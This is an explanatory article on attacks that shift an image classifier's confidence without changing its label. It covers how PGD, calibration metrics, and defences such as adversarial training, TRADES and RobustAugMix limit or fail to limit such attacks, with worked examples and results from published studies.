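# Does adversarial training against misclassification protect against attacks on model confidence?

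## What is an attack on a model's confidence?

A machine-learning classifier predicts a label for its input and assigns that label a probability, called the model's confidence. A confidence attack is a small change to the input that shifts the confidence without changing the predicted label. The better-known misclassification attack is a small change that makes the model predict a wrong label. The usual defence against misclassification attacks is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to raise its loss on the true label. Researchers disagree about whether this defence also limits confidence attacks.

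Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort chest X-rays into "normal", "infection" and "mass". If the classifier returns "normal" with a confidence of at least 0.90, the hospital files the image without further review. A radiologist reads all the others. The classifier labels a healthy patient's X-ray "normal" at 0.94. Someone then alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier still correctly returns "normal", but its confidence drops to 0.57, so the image goes to the radiologist. A monitor that tracks accuracy would not detect the change, because the label is the same. This hospital is invented, but *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites a system that tags chest radiographs as normal at high confidence to help radiologists decide. Selective prediction means acting on a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise deferring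 or rejecting it.

### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$,

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the confidence. If the X-ray had logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Logits of 3, 2.5 and 1 would give 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. The label is "normal" in both cases. Because the label depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on how far apart the logits are, a confidence attack can change the confidence without changing the label.

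Some systems use predictive entropy instead, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

With natural logarithms, the X-ray's entropy rises from 0.27 to 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Entropy and confidence usually move in opposite directions, but not always. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 but a lower entropy (0.67 against 0.95). So an attack that raises uncertainty by one measure may not raise it by the other.

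### Calibration, and how to measure it

A threshold of 0.90 is only useful if 0.90 means something. A model has good calibration when its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

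where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. They found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident even with no attacker present. The picture has since become more mixed, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) identified newer families of image classifiers that are both accurate and well calibrated.

The standard summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

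$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions from a classifier of cats, dogs and toads, six of them right. With five equal bins, the two lowest are empty and the other three look like this (wrong predictions in italics):

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
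|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.58, *0.51* | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 2/9 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.64, *0.63* | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 4/9 |
| 0.8–1.0 | *0.92*, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 3/9 |

The weighted gaps add up to about 0.10. Most of that comes from the top bin, where the model got two answers right but labelled a dog a toad with 0.92 confidence.

ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, each including its upper edge, the same nine predictions would have an ECE of about 0.18. ECE is also an average, and a model can score perfectly while being of little use. In Pavlovic's example, a model that answers "cat" with 0.7 confidence for every image has an ECE of zero on a set where seven of ten animals are cats.

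### What the attacker can change and know

Any claim about an attack or a defence holds for a stated threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The first assumption is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make to the input. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the original image $x$, with $\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$ under some norm. The $L_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm measures the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. An ε of 0.05 is therefore meaningless without its norm. Under $L_\infty$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, it lets the attacker shift every pixel value at once by up to about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

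The second assumption is how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its gradients, which describe how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. This is realistic when the developer has published the model's weights, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, assumes white-box access in that case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, and studies differ in which outputs they reveal. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) let the black-box attacker see only the predicted label; the attacker computes the perturbation on substitute models and transfers it to the target model. Obadinma and colleagues let the black-box attacker see the probabilities and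 use Square Attack, which searches at random for changes that improve the attacker's objective.

Most white-box studies use projected gradient descent (PGD), which *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes as the standard first-order attack, one that uses only gradients. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
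2. Run the model and compute the attacker's objective, for instance the loss on the true label.
3. Compute the gradient of that objective with respect to each pixel.
4. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that improves the objective, using only the sign of the gradient.
5. Project: pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and any that has left the valid range.
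6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Each step of the attack is $x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t))\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection and $J$ is an objective the attacker wants to raise. Obadinma and colleagues used a budget ε of 0.05, a step size α of 5/255 and ten iterations for their white-box attacks. At that step size, three steps in the same direction take a pixel to the edge of the budget.

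### Same tools, different goal

PGD works with any objective, so the same procedure can be used for both kinds of attack. In a misclassification attack, the objective is the loss on the true label, and the attacker succeeds once the image crosses the decision boundary, the line in input space where the predicted label changes. In a confidence attack, the objective is the confidence or the entropy, and the predicted label must not change. An underconfidence attack lowers confidence or raises uncertainty by pushing the image towards the boundary without crossing it. An overconfidence attack raises confidence by pushing the image further from the boundary.

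Galil and El-Yaniv point out that a perturbation too small to move an image across the decision boundary may still work as a confidence attack, since any movement changes the confidence score. The attacker can therefore use a smaller perturbation budget than a misclassification attack needs. A misclassification attack that only just moves an image across the boundary also tends to leave it with low confidence, so a system with a confidence threshold may send the image to a human anyway.

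Attacks on confidence can also be harder to detect than ordinary attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested three published detectors of adversarial inputs on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, using a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, one detector scored 100 against the ordinary Square Attack, 70.5 against its underconfidence version and 52.3 against its overconfidence version. The drop depends on the attack method, though, and the same detector still scored 94.2 against overconfidence attacks built with PGD.

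The label constraint makes the attack harder in one respect. Following the gradient that lowers confidence moves the input toward the decision boundary, and one step too many flips the label. When Obadinma and colleagues blocked every PGD update that changed the label, the attack performed poorly because this blocked too many updates. They solved this by applying only part of each update, with a dropout value of 0.95 for underconfidence attacks and 0.2 for overconfidence attacks.

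### Four forms of confidence attack

Obadinma and colleagues name four forms. Let $k$ be the label predicted for the clean image, and let $p_j(\tilde{x})$ be the probability of class $j$ on the altered image. The underconfidence attack minimises the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up, and the overconfidence attack minimises what separates the confidence from 1:

$$\text{underconfidence: } \; p_k(\tilde{x}) - \max_{j \neq k} p_j(\tilde{x}) \qquad\qquad \text{overconfidence: } \; 1 - p_k(\tilde{x})$$

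In both attacks, the model must still predict label $k$ for the altered image. The other two attacks combine these. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence where the model is right and raises it where the model is wrong. The random confidence attack draws a random target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it. This does less damage in theory but produces confidence values that look more natural.

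Only maximum miscalibration requires the true label, because the attacker has to know which predictions are right. The table shows how the black-box version, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, affects the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stays at 88.1 percent throughout.

| Form | True label needed? | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | No | 0.465 | 0.540 |
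| Overconfidence | No | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Yes | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | No | 0.514 | 0.558 |

Knowing the true labels helps the attacker only a little here, because the model is right on 88 percent of the images and lowering confidence everywhere is already close to the worst pattern. In theory, the attack could do much more damage. Obadinma and colleagues prove that maximum miscalibration can push ECE up to $1 - q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ is the number of classes. That would be 0.78 for Pavlovic's nine predictions and 0.99 for this ResNet, with every predicted label unchanged. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap between the theoretical maximum and their result to the limited number of iterations. The underconfidence objective probably contributes too, because it is fully satisfied by a tie between the top two classes, which can leave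 confidence at about one half, far above the theoretical floor of 1/100.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of networks that classify graph nodes, identifies another flaw in this kind of objective. Lowering the top class's score and raising the runner-up's can swap the two classes when they start close together, and the attack then ends early with a changed label. The image version avoids this by discarding any step that flips the label and continuing the search.

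For accurate models, ECE is a poor measure of overconfidence attacks because it can improve while the model's wrong answers become more convincing. The ECE of 0.124 in the overconfidence row looks mild next to the others, and on other models the attack improves ECE. A vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolutions) was somewhat underconfident on CIFAR-100, and raising its mean confidence from 0.882 to 0.974 lowered its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043.

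Raising confidence is also harder for the attacker than lowering it, at least in the black-box setting. Starting from images with confidence near 0.90 on the same ResNet, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For the vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884.

### Reversing the order of trust

Galil and El-Yaniv had described an attack of the maximum miscalibration type three years earlier, with a different target in mind. They wanted to spoil the ranking of predictions, so that wrong answers would come out as more trustworthy than right ones. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, write it as a single constrained problem:

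$$\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \; \gamma \cdot p_{\hat{y}}(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{\hat{y}}(x+\delta) \geq p_c(x+\delta) \text{ for every class } c,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the label predicted for the clean image, and γ is 1 if that label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Minimising the confidence lowers it, and minimising its negative raises it.

The original algorithm is simpler than PGD. It takes one gradient step of size ε to lower the model's confidence if the prediction is correct, or raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, the algorithm halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it returns the original image. The algorithm needs the true label, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a limitation. An attacker might use another accurate model's predictions instead, or might have a goal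 that doesn't depend on the true label. For example, someone who wants a lender to go bankrupt could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject".

The damage can be measured using two terms from selective prediction. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked SelectiveNet, a network trained specifically to decide which inputs to reject, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.005, little more than one step of an 8-bit image, the selective risk of the VGG16 version rose from 0.67 percent to 8.29 percent, while overall accuracy stayed at 93.54 percent. Their smallest budgets, 0.0005 and 0.00005, are less than one such step, so rounding to an ordinary image file would erase the changes. Those results are better evidence of the model's sensitivity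 than of a practical threat.

### Needless deferral and unwarranted acceptance

When an attack lowers a model's confidence, a system that defers cases below a confidence threshold will defer some it could have handled. Ledda and colleagues classify this as an attack on availability. In their example, a hospital uses a model to judge whether a patient's clinical data are enough for a diagnosis. Without medical knowledge or labels, an attacker can raise the model's uncertainty on every patient and overload the hospital with unnecessary tests, delaying diagnoses that may still be correct.

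When an attack raises confidence, the system accepts cases that a person should have checked. The attacker does not need to know which predictions are wrong, because raising confidence on every prediction includes the wrong ones. In the ResNet results above, a mean confidence of 0.996 implies that at least 92 percent of predictions lie above 0.95. A system with its threshold there would accept nearly every image, and its error rate among accepted images could approach the model's overall 12 percent. Obadinma and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to brake before a stop sign because its classifier was sure of the wrong label. User studies they review found that a few confidently wrong answers are enough to damage people's trust in a system, and that this trust recovers slowly.

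How much each harm matters depends on the model's accuracy. An overconfidence attack does harm through predictions that were already wrong, and a model that is right 97 percent of the time makes few such predictions to exploit. That model is more exposed to needless deferral, because its prediction was correct in almost every case that an underconfidence attack pushes below the threshold.

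## What do AT, TRADES and RobustAugMix constrain, and what do they leave free?

Adversarial training aims to make a model predict correct labels, but gradient-based training requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and predicted labels change abruptly. Standard adversarial training (AT), its variant TRADES and the augmentation-based method RobustAugMix therefore each replace the error rate with a smooth function of the model's predicted probabilities. The changes in confidence that a method penalises depend on the function it uses.

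### Adversarial training: the worst loss within the budget

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y(x)$ for an image $x$ with true label $y$. A probability of 0.95 on the true label costs 0.05, a probability of 0.51 costs 0.67, and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.00. Ordinary training minimises the average of this loss over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

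$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} -\log p_y(x + \delta; \theta) \right].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is a misclassification attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. One training step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
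2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image, with cross-entropy on the true label as the objective to raise.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of the model on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the altered images.

When an image comes up again, the attack starts over against the updated model. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale.

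Step 4 might not lower the worst-case loss, since changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, but neither assumption holds for a neural network attacked with PGD. As empirical support, they report that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

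### A correct label can hide a large drop in confidence

Robust accuracy, the usual score for these methods, is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It doesn't change if an attack lowers a healthy X-ray's probability of "normal" from 0.95 to 0.51. Confidence can fall further with more classes, because the top class only needs a higher probability than each other class. In a ten-class problem, a correct label can have a probability just above 0.10.

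AT's training loss does increase with this drop, from 0.05 to 0.67. Its gradient also keeps pushing the true class's logit up after the label is right. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to that logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability, so the upward push is 0.90 when $p_y$ is 0.10, 0.49 when it is 0.51, and 0.05 when it is 0.95. AT therefore trains the model with a loss that depends on confidence, even though the score researchers report from it does not measure confidence.

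The output with the highest loss can have the correct label even when the attacker could reach one with a wrong label. Suppose the attacker can reach two outputs, (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.55, 0), with the true class listed first. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so a search for the highest loss would choose the first, whose label is still correct. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, compared attack objectives on models that others had trained to be robust. On one CIFAR-100 model, an attack that raised cross-entropy left 48.1 percent of the labels correct, while an attack that compared the true class's logit with those of chosen rivals left 42.7 percent correct. Part of that difference may come from how well each objective guides the search, but both attacks had the same budget.

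### What a low adversarial loss implies

Let $L$ be the true maximum of the adversarial cross-entropy on one image. No alteration within the budget can produce a higher loss, so $-\log p_y(x+\delta) \leq L$ for every permitted δ. Rearranging gives a floor under the true class's probability:

$$p_y(x + \delta) \geq e^{-L}.$$

A worst-case loss of 0.05 keeps the true class's probability at or above 0.95, and a loss of 1.2 keeps it at or above 0.30. If the loss is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, this probability stays above one half, so the predicted label also stays correct. At a loss of 1.2, whether the label stays correct depends on how the other classes divide the remaining 0.70.

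This floor covers underconfidence attacks on correct answers. With the same budget and norm, an underconfidence attack chooses from the same altered images as AT's inner search, except that the label must not change, so it cannot push the true class below a floor that already holds for all of those images. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe the aim of an ordinary untargeted attack as "to reduce confidence in the true class", which is also what an underconfidence attack does on a correctly labelled image. AT's protection here depends on how far the worst-case loss has come down and whether that is far enough for the threshold in use. A hospital that files images at 0.90 confidence needs a worst-case loss below 0.11, which is far stricter than what a correct label requires. Ledda and colleagues argue that models robust to misclassification can also be robust to attacks on uncertainty, while *Improving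 Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* (Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to underconfidence attacks.

AT also offers partial protection against raised confidence in a wrong answer. If the loss is at most $L$, the true class has a probability of at least $e^{-L}$, so no wrong class can exceed $1 - e^{-L}$. With a loss of 1.2, that limit is 0.70. But the attacker may be able to raise the probability of a wrong class without changing that of the true class. For example, an output of 0.1 for the true class, 0.5 for one wrong class and 0.4 for another could become 0.1, 0.9 and 0. This nearly doubles the confidence in the wrong answer, while the cross-entropy stays at 2.30.

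AT's objective does not penalise raising confidence in a correct answer. Doing so lowers the loss, so the inner search, which seeks higher loss, moves away from such changes, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier to give the true class a probability of 1 on every altered image. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a hard-to-read X-ray "normal" with probability 0.60. If an attacker raises that to 0.95, the hospital files the image without review, and AT's loss on it falls from 0.51 to 0.05. The floor on the true class's probability limits such changes only indirectly. If that probability can never go below 0.82, it is already at least 0.82 on the clean image and can rise by at most 0.18.

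Standard AT's loss also places no limit on how confident the model may become about images from outside the training classes, with or without an attacker. If someone sends the chest classifier an X-ray of a knee, for example, none of "normal", "infection" and "mass" is correct. Cross-entropy needs a true label, and standard AT includes no images that lack one.

### TRADES: agreement between clean and altered predictions

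Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the labels. They split the robust error, the share of inputs an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can flip them. TRADES has one term for each. In the form that Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, give, the objective is

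$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log p_y(x) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big) \right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For clean probabilities $p$ and altered probabilities $q$ it is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote this term as a cross-entropy between the two predictions. With the clean prediction as the target, that differs from the KL divergence only by the entropy of the clean prediction, which doesn't depend on the altered image, so the inner search is the same.

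A TRADES training step differs from an AT step mainly in how it finds the altered image:

1. Run the model on the clean image and store its probabilities.
2. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the image. At the clean image itself the divergence is zero and so is its gradient, and PGD would have no direction to follow.
3. Run PGD to raise the divergence between the stored probabilities and those for the altered image. The label plays no part.
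4. Add the cross-entropy on the clean image to the weighted divergence, and update the parameters to lower the sum.

The public attack library Torchattacks implements this search with the same direction of divergence and the same small random start. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ran ten PGD steps of size 0.007 within a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how much clean accuracy the model loses. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small ResNet, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5 to 50.6 percent and clean accuracy fell from 91.3 to 81.7 percent. They used weights of 1 and 6 in their main experiments. The divergence term would be useless by itself, because a model that returned the same probabilities for every image would have zero divergence. Its confidence would be perfectly stable but carry no information. In a toy problem they analyse,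 the solution approaches such a constant classifier as the weight grows without limit.

### How far a small divergence limits confidence

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a limit on KL divergence into a limit on each probability:

$$|p_k - q_k| \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)} \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

If the worst-case divergence on an image is 0.05 nats, no class's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{0.025}$, or about 0.16. This limit is nearly exact in the middle of the range, where a probability of 0.60 could fall to 0.44. For probabilities near 1, solving the KL formula directly gives a tighter limit, so a class that starts at 0.95 must stay between about 0.85 and 0.99.

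TRADES penalises the maximum divergence over the whole budget, so a low value limits how much any permitted alteration can change the probabilities, whether it raises or lowers confidence. This limit applies even when the clean prediction is wrong, because the term contains no label. TRADES was motivated by the decision boundary and judged by robust accuracy, but describing it as an objective for labels only is partly wrong, because the divergence it minimises measures change in the full set of probabilities.

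The multiclass version of TRADES, which uses KL divergence, penalises changes in confidence in both directions. The theory behind TRADES covers only two classes and uses a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the label. Its penalty is $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$, where $x'$ is the altered image and $\phi$ is a non-increasing loss. If an alteration moves the score further from zero without changing its sign, this penalty falls or stays the same. The two-class theory would therefore permit an overconfidence attack that the KL version penalises. A researcher who wants protection in both directions has to check which form the code uses.

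A small divergence limits changes in the probabilities more directly than changes in the label. If each class's probability can change by at most 0.16, the top class could lose 0.16 and the runner-up could gain it, so a lead of less than about 0.32 may disappear. For example, an X-ray with 0.55 for "normal" and 0.45 for "infection" changes label if just over 0.05 shifts from "normal" to "infection".

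AT and TRADES also use different targets when the model is uncertain about an image. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.60 on the clean image. AT pulls the probability on the altered image towards 1. The divergence term in TRADES pulls it towards 0.60, while the cross-entropy term pulls the probability on the clean image upward.

### AugMix and RobustAugMix

RobustAugMix builds on AugMix, a method for coping with natural changes such as noise, blur and weather. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) trains a model to give similar predictions for an image and two randomly modified copies of it. To make each copy, the algorithm applies three separate chains of one to three simple operations to the image, such as a small rotation or a reduction in the number of colours. It averages the three results with random weights, then blends that average with the original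 image. Averaging keeps the copies varied without making them too unrealistic.

The loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a weighted Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence among the three predictions. To compute the divergence, one averages the predictions into $M = (p_1 + p_2 + p_3)/3$ and takes the mean distance from each prediction to that average:

$$\text{JS}(p_1, p_2, p_3) = \frac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, M) + \text{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, M) + \text{KL}(p_3 \,\|\, M)\big).$$

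AugMix generates both copies at random and never searches for the copy that would change the prediction most, so its loss is weak evidence of what an attacker could do.

Martinez-Martinez and Brown, in *RobustAugMix*, combined AugMix with adversarial training. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, write out the objective, in which an adversarial example takes the place of one of the two random copies:

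$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \, \text{JS}\big(p(x),\, p(g(x)),\, p(x + \delta^*)\big) \right],$$

where $g(x)$ is the random copy and λ is here a direct weight on the divergence. The adversarial example comes from a different loss than the one it enters. The alteration $\delta^*$ is the one that maximises cross-entropy on the true label, as in AT, and the training step then measures how far the resulting prediction is from the other two. TRADES uses the same quantity for both purposes.

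This mismatch affects which changes in confidence RobustAugMix limits. If the search is exact, $x + \delta^*$ is the permitted image on which the true class has its lowest probability. For example, if the true class has probability 0.95 on the clean image and 0.85 on $x + \delta^*$, no other alteration within the budget can push it below 0.85. Close agreement among the three predictions therefore limits lowered confidence on correct answers. It places no comparable limit on raised confidence, because the search does not target the image where the true class's probability is highest. RobustAugMix thus has a consistency term like that of TRADES but, like AT, searches for alterations that lower the true class's probability.

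Unlike cross-entropy, the JS divergence also has a maximum. If the predictions on the clean and random copies are identical, the divergence cannot exceed 0.64 nats, however wrong the prediction on the adversarial example is. The cross-entropy term uses only the clean image, so a badly misclassified adversarial example adds only a limited amount to the loss, scaled by λ. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that RobustAugMix traded some robust accuracy for high clean accuracy. Their own variant replaces the clean cross-entropy with cross-entropy on the adversarial example, which directly trains the model to predict the true class for that example, as AT does.

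The table shows three changes in confidence, each involving only two classes. For the JS column, the model's prediction is the same for the random copy as for the clean image.

| Change in confidence | Answer | Cross-entropy, before and after | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered, 0.95 to 0.51 | Correct | 0.05 → 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Raised, 0.60 to 0.95 | Correct | 0.51 → 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
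| Raised, 0.60 to 0.95 | Wrong | 0.92 → 3.00 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

AT heavily penalises the rise in confidence when the answer is wrong and rewards the same rise when the answer is correct. TRADES treats the two cases identically. The JS value in the middle row would rarely enter RobustAugMix's training loss, because a search for high cross-entropy would not select that altered image.

### Entropy can change while confidence stays put

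A limit on one class's probability leaves predictive entropy partly free, and the possible range widens with the number of classes. In a ten-class problem, let the top class have a probability of 0.6. If a single rival holds the other 0.4, the entropy is

$$-0.6\log 0.6 - 0.4\log 0.4 = 0.67 \text{ nats}.$$

If nine rivals share the 0.4 equally, each has 0.044 and the entropy is

$$-0.6\log 0.6 - 9 \times 0.044 \log 0.044 = 1.55 \text{ nats}.$$

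If the top class is the true one, the cross-entropy is 0.51 for both predictions. An attacker who moves the model from the concentrated prediction to the spread-out one more than doubles its entropy without changing AT's loss. A system that defers when entropy is above 1 nat would accept the concentrated prediction and defer the spread-out one.

TRADES does penalise this change, because the KL divergence covers all ten classes. The divergence from the concentrated prediction to the spread-out one is 0.88 nats, larger than the divergence for the drop from 0.95 to 0.51 in the table. But a small divergence limits entropy less tightly than it limits confidence. If the total probability that moves between classes is at most 0.16, a standard inequality allows the entropy of a ten-class prediction to change by up to 0.78 nats, a third of its maximum of 2.30.

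### The bounds need a worst-case loss that is actually low

The exponential floor and Pinsker's inequality are exact statements about a single image, given the true worst-case loss on that image, but training lowers the average loss over the training set. For example, four images with an adversarial loss of 0.05 and one with a loss of 2.3 have an average loss of 0.5. The true class's probability cannot fall below 0.95 on the first four, but the floor on the fifth is 0.10. Mądry and colleagues say that solving the min-max problem isn't enough and that the loss it reaches must also be small. They found that larger networks reach lower losses, and that small ones trained against PGD sometimes learned only to predict a single class.

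The worst case is also hard to measure because PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest one. If it misses a higher loss, the computed floor looks better than the real one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered closely with no outliers, but acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

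There is evidence that TRADES' search sometimes fails badly. Li and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. In one normal run, 24.4 percent of labels survived a ten-step PGD attack and 20.3 percent survived AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. In an unstable run, the figures were 28.7 and 10.4 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which the loss surface becomes so rugged that gradients stop leading the attack to harmful changes. They suggest that the model can overfit to the alterations found by TRADES' own search. The divergence logged during training could then be small even though nearby inputs produce much larger ones, and applying Pinsker's inequality to the logged value would give false assurance. With a weight of 1 on the divergence, the problem appeared in all ten runs at every batch size and learning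 rate they tried, but with a weight of 6 it appeared in at most one run in ten.

The largest gap is between training images and new ones. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tests AT on CIFAR-10 with a large ResNet. The model labels 85.1 percent of clean test images correctly, but only 54.7 percent under a 20-step PGD attack. When an altered image has the wrong label, the true class's probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. An attack can therefore lower the true class's probability to 0.50 or less on at least 45 percent of the test images. Stronger models narrow the gap without closing it. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's main comparison under the 8/255 budget, the best CIFAR-10 model kept about 71 percent of its labels, and its CIFAR-100 counterpart kept about 43 percent.

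These figures also give a minimum for the number of images open to an underconfidence attack. If an attacker can get a correctly labeled image misclassified within the budget, every image on the straight line between the clean image and the misclassified one is also within the budget. The probabilities change continuously along that line, so at some point the correct class ties with a rival for first place. Tied classes can have at most 0.50 each, so just before the tie the label is still correct and the confidence is about 0.50 or less. For the AT model with 85.1 percent clean accuracy and 54.7 percent robust accuracy, this applies to roughly 30 percent of all test images. Robust accuracy doesn't show whether the 54.7 percent that stay correctly classified under attack are safe, since an attack may lower their confidence a long way without reaching a tie.

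## What is the case that adversarial training does protect confidence?

Ledda and colleagues make the fullest case that adversarial training protects confidence, though other researchers report the opposite. They argue that a model trained against misclassification attacks also resists attacks on its uncertainty, so developers can use existing robust models instead of building a special defence. They support this with a proof for two-class problems and attacks on 23 adversarially trained image classifiers. The version published in Pattern Recognition in October 2025 adds a test on semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image.

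### Robust models start out less confident

The argument builds on an earlier finding that robust models were significantly underconfident, which made their calibration worse. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reported this about the models collected for its public leaderboard of image classifiers trained to resist misclassification. The leaderboard ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a fixed perturbation budget for each dataset. To keep the ranking reliable, it excludes some kinds of defence, such as classifiers with random outputs, that tend to make attacks harder to run without making the model more robust. A companion library offers more than 80 of the models for download.

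*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) compared 71 models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same architecture, measuring overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary models were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and the robust models were less confident in both cases. Under a PGD misclassification attack, the ordinary models were more confident when wrong than when right. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because some robust models trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts didn't have.

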